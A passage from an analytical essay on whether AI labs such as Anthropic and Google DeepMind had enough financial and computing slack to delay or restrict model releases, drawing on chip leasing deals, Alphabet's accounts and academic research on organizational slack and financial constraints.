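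*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because the company had already moved its training to the larger Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware describes Colossus 1 as a retired training site that SpaceX found a way to earn money from. The chips may simply have been poorly suited to SpaceX's needs. Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips, and in training, thousands of chips work through each step together, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Serving customers doesn't require such close coordination, so chips like these are spare capacity for that work but not for training the next Grok model.

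SpaceX may also have freed some of the chips by shutting down models that customers were using. The night before the announcement, it gave users of Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models about two weeks' notice of the shutdown. Willison wondered whether those models had been running on Colossus 1. If they had, SpaceX was using recoverable slack, and doing so disrupted people who had built products on those models.

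The explanation about old chips doesn't cover the later rentals. By June, Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2, which SpaceX had kept for its own work, and Google had become a customer. SpaceX may have had more chips there than it could use, or it may have decided that rent was worth more than additional research on Grok. Anthropic's payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Epoch AI describes the rentals as an overhaul of SpaceX's business model.

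Renting out chips shows that the owner preferred the rent to using them itself. It doesn't prove that the chips were idle, but it may be enough for an argument about discretion. If SpaceX had claimed in May that it had no chips for testing a new Grok model, an outsider could have answered that it was leasing out an entire data center. That answer would be weaker a few months later, because SpaceX had by then promised the chips to Anthropic. Neither side can use the 90-day exit until the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

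Anthropic's access to the chips is less secure than it would be under an ordinary lease. Musk said that SpaceX could take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", and Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

### How a shortage changes the price of a delay

A lab that postpones a training run frees the chips that the run would have used. If paying customers are waiting, the lab can serve them with those chips, so a short lab may find such a delay cheaper than a well-supplied one does. Nobody has measured this effect, so the argument rests on reasoning:

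price of postponing a run = revenue and funding lost because the next model comes later − extra income from the freed chips

Suppose two labs each postpone a training run for three months, and each loses $3 billion because its next model comes out later. Each run would have used $1 billion of computing, which the lab must pay for either way. The first lab is short of chips, so it can use 60% of the freed capacity to serve waiting customers, who pay $3 for every dollar's worth of computing. This earns it an extra $1.8 billion and lowers its price of restraint to $1.2 billion. The second lab already serves everyone who wants its products, so its freed chips earn nothing and its price of restraint stays at $3 billion. If each lab has $6 billion uncommitted, the cover ratio is 5 for the first lab and 2 for the second.

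If the lab that is short of chips instead uses the freed ones to replace capacity it was renting at emergency prices, its gain is the rent it saves. An outsider should count either the saved rent or the extra sales for each chip, not both.

The gain depends on how many chips a postponed run frees. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models took about 10% of its research and training computing in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, test runs and making training data, which a lab might continue during a delay. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share as OpenAI's, postponing all of them in the first half of 2026 would have freed about 7% of its total computing, equal to about a quarter of what it used for paying customers.

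Yearly averages understate the share of a lab's computing that a training run uses while it is under way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those chips made up 10% to 26% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024, and a larger share when the run began. Postponing one big run could therefore relieve a severe shortage for a few months.

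The argument assumes the freed chips can serve customers. Some chips may be in the wrong place or have too little memory for the model customers want, and the lab may need weeks to adapt its software. The argument also assumes the waiting customers are willing to pay. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, but the customers it turned away may bring in less than the average. Extra capacity would also eventually exceed demand.

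Delaying a model can also prolong the chip shortage that makes the delay less expensive. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, while preserving Anthropic's margins. If the next model needs far fewer chips for the same work, postponing it means serving customers with the less efficient model for longer. The extra chips this uses, together with the revenue lost by releasing the model later, could cancel the gain from the chips the delay frees.

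Holding back a finished model is different because the lab has already used the computing needed to train it. A chip shortage still matters if the new model needs more computing per answer than the old ones. Releasing it widely would then take chips away from products that already sell, so a lab short of chips gives up less by restricting the model than a lab with chips to spare.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

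In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but gave it only to a limited set of partners in a cyberdefense program. In the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Skeptics suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips to serve it to everyone. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety.

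There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of chips. Customers were hitting limits and outages before the announcement, and the prospectus later confirmed that demand had consistently exceeded capacity. The evidence that the shortage caused the restriction is much weaker. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic restricted the model because it lacked computing power, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those investors and had no obvious way of knowing. The security expert Bruce Schneier said only that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to share the model more widely, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article. Lee also mentions outside analyses suggesting that Mythos was less of a leap than Anthropic implied, which would weaken the safety explanation without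 supporting the one about chips.

The way Anthropic restricted Mythos favors the safety explanation. A lab that is only short of chips can set a high price or a low usage limit and sell to anyone who accepts it. Anthropic already limited usage of its other models, but for Mythos it chose partners who would use the model for defense. Soon afterwards, OpenAI reportedly gave a similar model to a limited group of customers, so a second lab had some reason for caution, though OpenAI may also have been short of chips.

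The timing of Anthropic's later release of a comparable model fits both the safety explanation and the capacity explanation. In June it made Fable 5 generally available, with safeguards that pass risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. The safety explanation predicts a wider release once such safeguards are ready. The capacity explanation predicts one once more chips arrive, and Anthropic had gained Colossus 1 in May. The safeguards themselves fit only the safety explanation, because a chip shortage wouldn't explain why a lab singled out questions about biology.

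Executives may have judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and also known that they couldn't have served it widely. The public evidence supports security as a real reason, but it can't show whether Anthropic would have made the same choice with chips to spare. Whatever the motive, the shortage meant that Anthropic gave up less by restricting Mythos, because the freed chips could serve customers already waiting for other Claude models. An outsider can conclude that Anthropic was able to withhold a leading model for about two months while it was short of chips.

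## Google DeepMind and its parent's resources

Google DeepMind can run out of money only if Alphabet does, or if Alphabet stops paying for it. Managers above the lab control how much of Alphabet's slack reaches it, because they decide its budget, its share of Google's chips and its say over releases. When the lab's executives say they had no choice, they may be describing limits that Alphabet could have lifted.

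If Google DeepMind wanted to hold back a finished model for three months, at a cost of $1 billion, its parent Alphabet could easily pay, since it takes in about $1.4 billion a day. But the lab still couldn't wait if Alphabet's chief executive had promised customers the model by June and refused to move the date. An outsider therefore has to estimate what Alphabet could afford and also find out who could have authorized the delay.

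### Alphabet's cash and spending

At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, nearly twice what it had six months earlier, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Marketable securities accounted for $90.4 billion of the increase, but Alphabet bought only $9.8 billion of them, net of sales and maturities. Most of the other $81 billion or so probably came from its stake in SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. Shares are a less dependable reserve than government bonds, and Alphabet's equity investments lost $8.7 billion in the next quarter. A cautious estimate of its available slack would leave out the $81 billion and start from about $162 billion.

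Alphabet also brings in a lot of cash, but it now spends all of it on data centers and servers. The first column below comes from Alphabet's filing. The second combines cash flow figures from Finance.ua's *Акції Alphabet обвалилися після звіту* (2026) with financing figures from Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
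|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | 42.3 |
| Capital spending | 80.6 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow (the difference) | 4.3 | −9.1 |
| New borrowing | 56.2 | 28.7 |
| Share sales | 49.6 | 12.4 |

Alphabet plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026 and expects a significant increase in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so the plan leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months. Its long-term debt more than doubled in the first half of the year, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion.

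Alphabet's purchase commitments and other contractual obligations came to $811 billion at the end of June, not far below Anthropic's total. About $201 billion of that was short-term. Alphabet can pay much more of its bill from its existing business, since its operating cash flow is running at about $169 billion a year. In billions of dollars, a rough estimate of what it would have left after a year without borrowing or selling shares is

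162 + 169 − 201 = 130

This estimate counts some bills twice, because operating cash flow already accounts for payments such as energy. It also leaves out anything Alphabet buys without a prior commitment. Neither error is likely to matter for a delay of a few months, so Google DeepMind can't plausibly claim that delaying one model would have exhausted its parent's money.

Alphabet has promised to cover up to $51.4 billion of other companies' obligations, but only if those companies fail. It has agreed to provide about $24 billion more of these backstops for data centers and energy supply. If demand for AI collapsed, Alphabet might have to pay just as its own cloud revenue fell. This risk matters little to an argument about a three-month delay, but more to one about a long industry-wide pause.

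### Why a rich company sold shares

On June 1, Alphabet announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares. The Tech Portal's *Google's parent Alphabet confirms $80Bn equity raise plan for AI expansion* (2026) describes three parts: $30 billion from public offerings, $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and up to $40 billion from an "at-the-market" program, through which Alphabet can sell shares gradually at the market price. PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised the total to $84.75 billion two days later.

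Semafor's *Alphabet to sell $80 million in stock to fund AI buildout* (2026), whose headline should read "billion", says Alphabet hadn't offered shares for 20 years and that even its vast revenues can't keep pace with its AI buildout. This makes the sale look like a sign of scarcity. But Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Announcement)*, a British broker's note, concludes that the company was raising money from "a position of strength, not distress", since the $80 billion was under 2% of its market value.

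Alphabet can be short of money and still have slack, because it is short only relative to its plans. It expected to spend about twice as much on capital projects in 2026 as in 2025. If it had held spending at the 2025 level of roughly $90 billion, its business would have generated nearly $80 billion more than those projects needed. Nohria and Gulati define slack relative to planned output, and by that definition the plan leaves little. By Cyert and March's definition, Alphabet still has a lot of slack if it could build less without losing the customers, staff and investors it depends on.

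Alphabet has some reason to think it couldn't build much less. AI offers people alternatives to Google's search engine, and The Straits Times's *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) calls staying at the forefront "existential" for the company. This supports heavy spending, but it doesn't show that Alphabet needed to spend $200 billion rather than $150 billion.

The $80 billion figure also overstates how much new money was meant for AI. Alphabet set aside about half of it for taxes due when employees receive their shares, according to DNA India's *Sundar Pichai's Google to invest $80 billion in AI*. But selling shares to pay those taxes would free cash that Alphabet could spend on chips.

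Share buybacks are a better sign of past slack because they give shareholders money that the company usually has no obligation to pay out. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, although it still had board approval to buy another $69.5 billion. An outsider testing a decision from early 2025 can therefore point to $28.3 billion that Alphabet could have used to cover the cost of waiting. By 2026 it had redirected that kind of money into buildings and machines, which it can't easily turn back into cash.

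The fundraising is also evidence of potential slack. Investors bought nearly $50 billion of new Alphabet shares in June, and some have bought its bonds that mature in 2126. But Alphabet's shares fell by roughly 9% to 11% in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results in October, partly because investors worried about its spending. Those investors might welcome a decision to build less, so some forms of restraint might not make Alphabet's funding more expensive.

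### How Google divides its chips

Alphabet describes its AI infrastructure as a foundation shared by Search, YouTube, Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and smaller businesses such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Outsiders don't know how much each one gets. Alphabet's accounts report a loss of $11.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly shared AI research. That was about 14% of the operating profit of Google Services, the division that includes search, advertising and YouTube. The category also includes other costs, and some AI work may appear elsewhere in the accounts, so the loss is only a rough guide to AI spending and isn't Google DeepMind's budget.

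Chips are harder for the lab to get than money. When Alphabet announced its share sale, it said that demand for its AI products exceeded its supply. The lab's experiments and safety tests therefore compete with paying customers for chips. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Chips rented to customers contribute to that reported profit, while chips used for another month of safety testing appear in the accounts only as a cost. This gives Alphabet's managers a reason to favor customers, but it isn't evidence that they have refused the lab any chips it asked for.

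One of those customers is the lab's competitor Anthropic, whose large orders for Google's cloud services and chips could be a sign that Google has more than it needs.

The evidence that Google has surplus computing capacity is weak. Google has rented capacity from SpaceX, which would make little sense if it had suitable idle chips. Google is more likely choosing to sell scarce capacity because the sales are profitable. It also owns shares in its rival Anthropic, so it can gain from Anthropic's growth as well as from the rent Anthropic pays.

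Google's contract with Anthropic may not take chips away from Google DeepMind, because a large long-term contract can justify building a data center that Google wouldn't otherwise have built. In that case, canceling the contract would leave Google with fewer chips in total, and Google DeepMind might gain none. But if limits on chip production or power connections keep Google from expanding, each chip for Anthropic is one that Google DeepMind can't have.

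If Google DeepMind said it lacked the chips for a longer safety test, an outsider could reply that Alphabet was supplying a competitor on an enormous scale and could have kept some of that capacity. As with SpaceX's rentals, that would be a good reply to Alphabet only until it signed the contracts. It would be a poor reply at any time to the head of Google DeepMind, who doesn't run the cloud business. Alphabet can use rented chips again when the contract ends, but not chips it has sold outright.

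### Who decides on releases

The head of Google DeepMind has less formal independence than the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up running the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as senior vice president rather than chief executive, according to Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive.

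The lab also shares its safety checks with other parts of Google. On an investor call about AI responsibility, Alphabet described a team that tests Google DeepMind's models against company policies and works with product teams on launches. Under the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities, councils at both the lab and Google may review the response when a model nears a risk threshold. These arrangements show that several groups can raise objections, but not that the lab could stop a release Pichai wanted or insist on one he opposed.

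Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure. They argued that a single company shouldn't control powerful AI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Google ended the talks in 2021.

The lab's finances help explain why it had little bargaining power. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt that year. Alphabet's slack let DeepMind do research for years without pressure to make a profit, but it also made the lab dependent on Alphabet. With more autonomy, DeepMind might have had a clearer right to hold back its work, but it would have needed its own funding unless Google had kept paying.

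In 2023, after ChatGPT surprised Google, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group. The combined lab became responsible for the models in Google's products, which gave it more influence inside the company but also tied its work more closely to other divisions' launch dates.

### LaMDA and Bard

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but didn't offer the public an open chatbot based on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next month, Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that mistakes would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a small company's, according to CNBC's *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology* (2022). Less than two months later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA.

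Alphabet's slack can't explain the change, because the company could have afforded to wait in both years. It had about $140 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2021 and about $114 billion a year later, after spending about $59 billion on buybacks. If delaying Bard another three months had cost 1% of a year's search revenue, or about $1.6 billion, Alphabet's reserves at the end of 2022 would have covered that cost about 70 times, ignoring commitments and incoming cash. The 1% is a guess, but the true cost could have been many times higher without threatening Alphabet's survival.

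Google gave up little by keeping LaMDA back while no rival offered a popular chatbot. It may even have done so to protect its search advertising, so the delay isn't clear evidence of caution about safety. Once ChatGPT appeared, Google had more to lose by waiting. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that Page and Brin, who control most of Alphabet's votes, met executives to discuss the company's response. They had accepted the delay for a year and a half but may no longer have been willing to.

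The launch also gives a rare view of how Google made a release decision. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that reviewers working for Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-AI reviews, judged that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. It also reports that Gennai overruled them. Gennai said she added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch. In both accounts, people above the reviewers knew about the objection and went ahead.

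Google rushed to release Bard, and an advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake cost Alphabet's shareholders about $100 billion in market value in a day, though it didn't reduce the company's cash. Alphabet's shares might also have fallen if Google had kept waiting. Still, executives who count the risk of a falling share price when considering a delay should also count it when considering a rushed release.

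### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, would come out in June, but it didn't. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the model was weak at programming and that new training data added in late June helped less than expected, so Google restarted part of its development. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Google might have shelved the model, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30.

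A lab shows restraint when it gives up something it could have had, such as revenue from a model that customers want, so shelving a model because it performs badly doesn't count. Google had no competitive flagship to give up, and it kept working to make its models more capable. The episode is therefore no evidence that Google would hold back a strong model because it was dangerous.

The third quarter of 2026 (July to September) is useful evidence about what Alphabet could survive, because it was almost exactly the period in which Google was without the promised flagship. Alphabet's revenue rose 25% from a year earlier, its operating profit rose 30%, and Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. Growth in search revenue slowed to 12%, from 17% in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), but nothing links the slowdown to the missing model. If Google later says that it can't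 afford to delay a flagship by three months, an outsider can point to this quarter, when Alphabet's revenue and profit grew without one.

Google did suffer in other ways. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on July 16 after news of the delay. SemiAnalysis pointed to an index that ranked Google eighth among AI labs. During the summer, Google also lost several of its best-known researchers, including Dean, who left to start a company. The Straits Times reports that the departures could make recruiting harder, and that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts thought developers might build less around Google's technology if its best models fell behind. The financial effects may take more than a quarter to appear in the accounts. It is also unclear how much of this the delay caused, since researchers may leave for many reasons.

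Pichai and the founders may also tolerate an unavoidable delay more readily than one the lab chooses. The alternative to delaying Gemini 3.5 Pro was to release a disappointing product. If Kavukcuoglu asked to hold back the best model in the world for three months, Alphabet's finances might look the same, but the managers above him would be giving up much more.

Gemini 4 Argon looks closer to such a case, because Google restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Google may have been worried about misuse, or it may have lacked the chips to serve everyone, as it had been telling investors since June. It may also have been releasing the model in stages to find faults, as companies often do. As with Claude Mythos Preview, more detail would help separate these explanations, especially how Google chose the first users and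 what changed before it admitted others. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports that by October 28 Alphabet was promoting Argon to investors as one of its new models and had just released another, Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if Google restricted Argon for safety, it still released another Gemini 4 model within a month.

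## What research on slack warns against

By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet was spending more than its business brought in but still had a large cash balance, which makes it hard to tell whether money was scarce. Researchers have had the same problem with ordinary companies for decades. Their findings often conflict, but they give outsiders good reason to be careful about what they infer from a large balance.

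### Ratios that disagree

Researchers who compare thousands of firms can't work out each one's necessary payments, so they use ratios from published accounts. Gruener and Raastad (2015), in *Financial Slack and Firm Performance during Economic Downturn*, use the three most common:

available slack ≈ current assets ÷ current liabilities

recoverable slack ≈ selling, general and administrative expenses ÷ sales

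potential slack ≈ equity ÷ total debt

Current assets are cash and other assets the firm expects to turn into cash within a year. Current liabilities are what it must pay within a year. Selling, general and administrative expenses are roughly its overhead. Some researchers use debt to equity instead of equity to debt, so a high figure means little slack.

These ratios can lead to opposite conclusions about one firm. Suppose a lab has $30 billion of current assets, $50 billion of equipment and $10 billion of current liabilities, and owes $20 billion in convertible notes that aren't due for years. Its current ratio is 3, and its equity is 80 − 30 = $50 billion, so its equity-to-debt ratio is 2.5. Then investors triple their valuation of the lab, which raises the notes to $60 billion in its accounts. Its equity falls to $10 billion and its equity-to-debt ratio to about 0.17, while its current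 ratio stays at 3. The standard measure of potential slack has fallen by more than nine-tenths, even though investors have become keener to buy the lab's shares. Anthropic's $72.4 billion revaluation charge in the first half of 2026 pushed its accounts in the same direction.

The other two ratios also fit labs badly. The current ratio can omit much of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic had to pay within a year, because a purchase commitment usually becomes a liability only when the supplier delivers. The overhead ratio leaves out research computing, which may be a lab's largest recoverable resource, because companies normally report it under research and development. A one-off cost can also raise the overhead ratio without adding slack. If Anthropic counted its $2 billion donation charge as overhead, the charge alone added about 12 percentage points to its third-quarter ratio.

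Gruener and Raastad tested whether German firms that entered the 2008 financial crisis with more slack came through it better. They averaged each firm's financial ratios from 2004 to 2007 and compared them with its later performance. Firms with high current ratios did no better. Firms with more equity relative to debt or more overhead relative to sales did do better, although each additional amount of overhead helped less than the last. Fourteen of 23 earlier studies used the current ratio to measure available slack, but a researcher who used only that ratio here would have concluded that slack did not help firms in the crisis.

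A larger comparison found that measures of slack overlap only loosely. *An empirical analysis on the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance*, by Argilés-Bosch, Garcia-Blandón and colleagues, calculated six slack ratios for 1,453 American manufacturers between 1979 and 2009. The strongest correlation was 0.54, between working capital relative to assets and equity relative to debt, so either measure accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. Firms with more absorbed slack, such as inventory and overhead, tended to have lower profitability and faster sales growth the next year, while firms with more working capital tended to have higher profitability and slower sales growth.

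Two smaller studies suggest which measures deserve more trust. *An examination of the relationship between financial slack and organizational strategy* compared absolute and relative measures of slack in two industries and found that only the absolute measures were consistently related to the strategies firms chose. Guha (2016), in *Organizational slack in declining firms and surviving firms*, compared companies that went bankrupt with companies that survived. The two groups differed in available and potential slack in every year, and the bankrupt companies' available slack fell significantly over their last five years. Recoverable slack did not distinguish the groups.

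An outsider judging a lab should therefore work in dollars, from its cash and the dates its bills are due, and use ratios only as a reason to look closer. Guha's result supports using cash to test a claim that a lab would have run out of money, but it does not similarly support counting overhead. Ratios are hard to apply to AI labs because a ratio of 3 means little without similar firms to compare it with. Argilés-Bosch and colleagues compared each firm with others in the same industry and year. They also excluded service companies and any firm with less than 20 years of data, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not have qualified.

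### Cash as a sign of worry

Slack is partly the result of managers' choices. They decide how much cash to keep, and they may keep a lot because they expect trouble. Under what economists call the precautionary motive, a firm holds cash in case it needs money when outside funding is expensive or unavailable.

In a 1999 study of listed American firms between 1971 and 1994, Tim Opler, Lee Pinkowitz, René Stulz and Rohan Williamson found that firms with riskier cash flows and better growth opportunities held more cash relative to their other assets. Firms with the easiest access to capital markets, such as large companies with credit ratings, held less. In 2009, Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and Stulz found that the average share of assets that American industrial firms held in cash more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. They attributed this largely to riskier cash flows and to the growing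 importance of research and development, which is hard to fund by borrowing.

Available and potential slack may therefore move in opposite directions, because a firm can run down its cash when it is sure of its investors but will build it up when it doubts them. In these studies, heavy research spending and unpredictable income were associated with large cash balances, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both. If a lab holds $100 billion in cash, the amount may reflect how badly the lab thinks its next funding round could go.

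Such fears can be reasonable. Research that Gruener and Raastad cite found that American banks' lending to large borrowers fell by as much as 47% during the financial crisis. Finance chiefs seem to plan for such events. In an American survey published in 2001, they ranked financial flexibility as the most important influence on how much their firms borrowed.

A lab can still spend some of its precautionary reserve, though. Suppose a lab with $100 billion burns $40 billion a year and wants to be able to survive two years without new investors. It needs to reserve $80 billion, which leaves $20 billion. If a delay would cost $2 billion, subtracting the reserve lowers the cover ratio from 50 to 10, so the lab could still pay for the delay many times over. If it wanted to survive two and a half years, however, the reserve would take all $100 billion, and the dispute would be about whether the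 last six months of protection were necessary. Executives who cite the need for a reserve should be able to say how bad a period it is meant to cover.

The precautionary motive applies well to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have depended on outside capital whose supply can change within months. It explains much less about Google DeepMind. Alphabet has some of the easiest access to capital of any company, and part of its balance comes from gains on shares it already owned, so the size of that balance is weak evidence of what its managers fear.

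### Detecting constraint from outside

If a large cash balance can mean either freedom or worry, an outsider might instead check whether the firm is financially constrained. Economists use that term for a firm whose outside funding quickly becomes very expensive, or unavailable, as it seeks more. Outsiders can't observe this directly, and economists have argued since the 1980s about which signs indicate it.

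In 1988, Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen reasoned that a firm with easy access to outside money would invest whenever it had a good project, whether or not it had just had a good year. A constrained firm would have to wait until its own business brought in the cash. Simplified, their test was

investment = a + b × investment opportunities + c × cash flow

where c measures how closely investment follows cash flow once the test has allowed for the firm's opportunities. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?*, recount what happened next. In a sample of 422 firms from 1970 to 1984, c was especially large among the 49 that paid low dividends or none. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen took this as evidence that constraints were important, on the assumption that a firm paying so little to shareholders probably needed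 the cash.

Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales checked that assumption in 1997 by reading the annual reports of the same 49 firms. They counted each firm in each year as one case, and in only 15% of cases found evidence that the firm couldn't fund the investments it wanted. The value of c was highest among the firms that looked least constrained. In a later exchange, they kept to their conclusion in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are Not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints* (Kaplan and Zingales, 2000).

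The test can fail partly because good business raises both cash flow and the value of investing, and no measure of opportunities captures this fully. Labs are an extreme case. When demand for ChatGPT exceeded expectations in 2025, OpenAI took in more money and bought more computing capacity. Someone who saw only that its spending rose with its revenue might conclude that it had been waiting for the cash, when it may have been responding to demand.

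Kaplan and Zingales's reading of annual reports is limited by its reliance on what managers choose to disclose. In 2001, Owen Lamont, Christopher Polk and Jesús Saá-Requejo nevertheless used the classification of those 49 firms to build an index from five accounting figures, including debt, dividends and cash. Later users applied the index to thousands of other firms and labeled the top third constrained every year, which assumes that constraints are as common in a boom as in a crash.

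Researchers use four other measures of financial constraint: whether a firm has paid dividends, whether it has a credit rating, an index based on size and age, and an index estimated from a model of the cost of raising equity. The Kaplan–Zingales index treats cash as a sign that a firm is unconstrained, but firms that the other four classify as constrained hold more cash than those they classify as unconstrained.

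Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist tested all five by looking for events that would expose a real constraint. American firms can deduct interest from taxable profit, so when a state raises its corporate tax, unconstrained firms will borrow more and constrained firms won't be able to. The second test uses changes in a state's tax on banks, which alter how much banks want to lend there. An unconstrained firm can find the money elsewhere. The last test looks at what firms do after selling new shares. Between 1989 and 2012, listed American firms paid out 48.4% of the proceeds to shareholders within the same year, which would make no sense for a firm that struggled to raise equity.

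The two tax tests compared firms in states that changed a tax with firms in neighboring states that didn't, so that a local recession would affect both groups. To check that the tests could detect constraint at all, the researchers also ran them on private companies and on issuers of junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade.

| Event | Listed firms labeled constrained | Private firms | Junk-bond issuers |
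|---|---|---|---|
| A state raises its corporate tax | Borrowed more, by 1.2% to 2.1% of assets | No significant increase, except among the largest | No significant increase |
| A state raises its tax on banks | Did not borrow less | Borrowed less, by 0.4% of assets for each percentage point of tax | Borrowed less |
| The firm sells new shares | Raised payouts to shareholders | Cut dividends | Did not raise payouts |

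Listed firms that researchers had classed as financially constrained behaved much like the others. But they were younger and smaller, grew faster and spent more on research, so the measures had probably been identifying growing firms. The published version, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2016), reports only two tests, one of borrowing after tax rises and one of payouts after share sales, and reaches the same conclusion.

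Being young, spending heavily on research and paying no dividend don't identify constrained firms among listed companies, so these features shouldn't excuse a lab either. This finding helps critics of the labs, because executives sometimes suggest that such a company is bound to have few options.

But the tests don't prove that any lab was unconstrained. The corporate tax test leaves out loss-making years, because a firm without profits gains nothing from deducting interest, so it can't be applied to a company like OpenAI. The tax changes were also small. The average rise was 1.31 percentage points, and a firm that can borrow an extra 1% or 2% of its assets might still be unable to raise half their value. When a lab says that investors wouldn't have replaced a $30 billion round, the dispute is about whether it could have raised a very large sum. OpenAI's difficulties in the autumn of 2026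 are better evidence about that than any of the five measures.

OpenAI's private status doesn't establish that it is financially constrained. Small private firms looked constrained in these tests, but the largest ones behaved more like listed companies, and OpenAI is far larger than a typical private firm. For Alphabet, the test based on share sales is only suggestive. The company stopped buying back shares in 2026, the year it sold new ones. Continued buybacks would have been good evidence that it could raise equity easily, but a company might stop them either because it is constrained or because it prefers to spend the money on something else.

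### What firms do with spare money

In 1986, Michael Jensen gave the best-known argument that slack is dangerous. He defined free cash flow as the cash a firm has left after funding every project that is worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like this money, but managers gain power, and often pay, from running a bigger firm, so they are tempted to spend it on growth that isn't worthwhile. Jensen thought debt was a useful remedy because it forces managers to pay cash out. As Gruener and Raastad point out, some economists who share his view conclude that the best level of slack is zero and expect managers to be reluctant to reveal slack to shareholders.

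If Jensen was right, a lab with money to spare is more likely to build another data center than to wait three months. Its plans are also a poor guide to its needs, because managers can easily hide slack in an ambitious plan. Jensen's remedy was debt, which commits future cash so that managers can't waste it. Long-term computing contracts do the same at the labs, but they also make it harder for managers to use that cash for a delay.

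Jensen's argument applies only partly to AI labs. It fits mature companies with more cash than good projects, such as those in the oil industry, his example. Labs say they have more good projects than they can fund. Opler and colleagues also found little evidence that firms with unusually large cash balances quickly spent them on investment or acquisitions. Those balances shrank mostly because of operating losses, which a precautionary reserve is meant to cover.

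Slack may also encourage firms to experiment. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, combined this idea with Jensen's concern about discipline. They predicted that innovation would rise with slack up to a point and then fall, in an inverted U, because departments with too little slack can't risk projects that might fail, while those with too much start weak projects and are slow to end them. They found this pattern in survey data from 264 departments of two multinational corporations. In a 1997 article on the same departments, Nohria and Gulati blamed the decline on complacency and lax controls, and argued that an intermediate level of slack is best in any organization.

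It would be tempting to place each lab on that curve and say that Anthropic, after its listing, has passed the peak. The evidence doesn't allow it. Researchers usually test for a curve with an equation of the form

performance = a + b × slack + c × slack²

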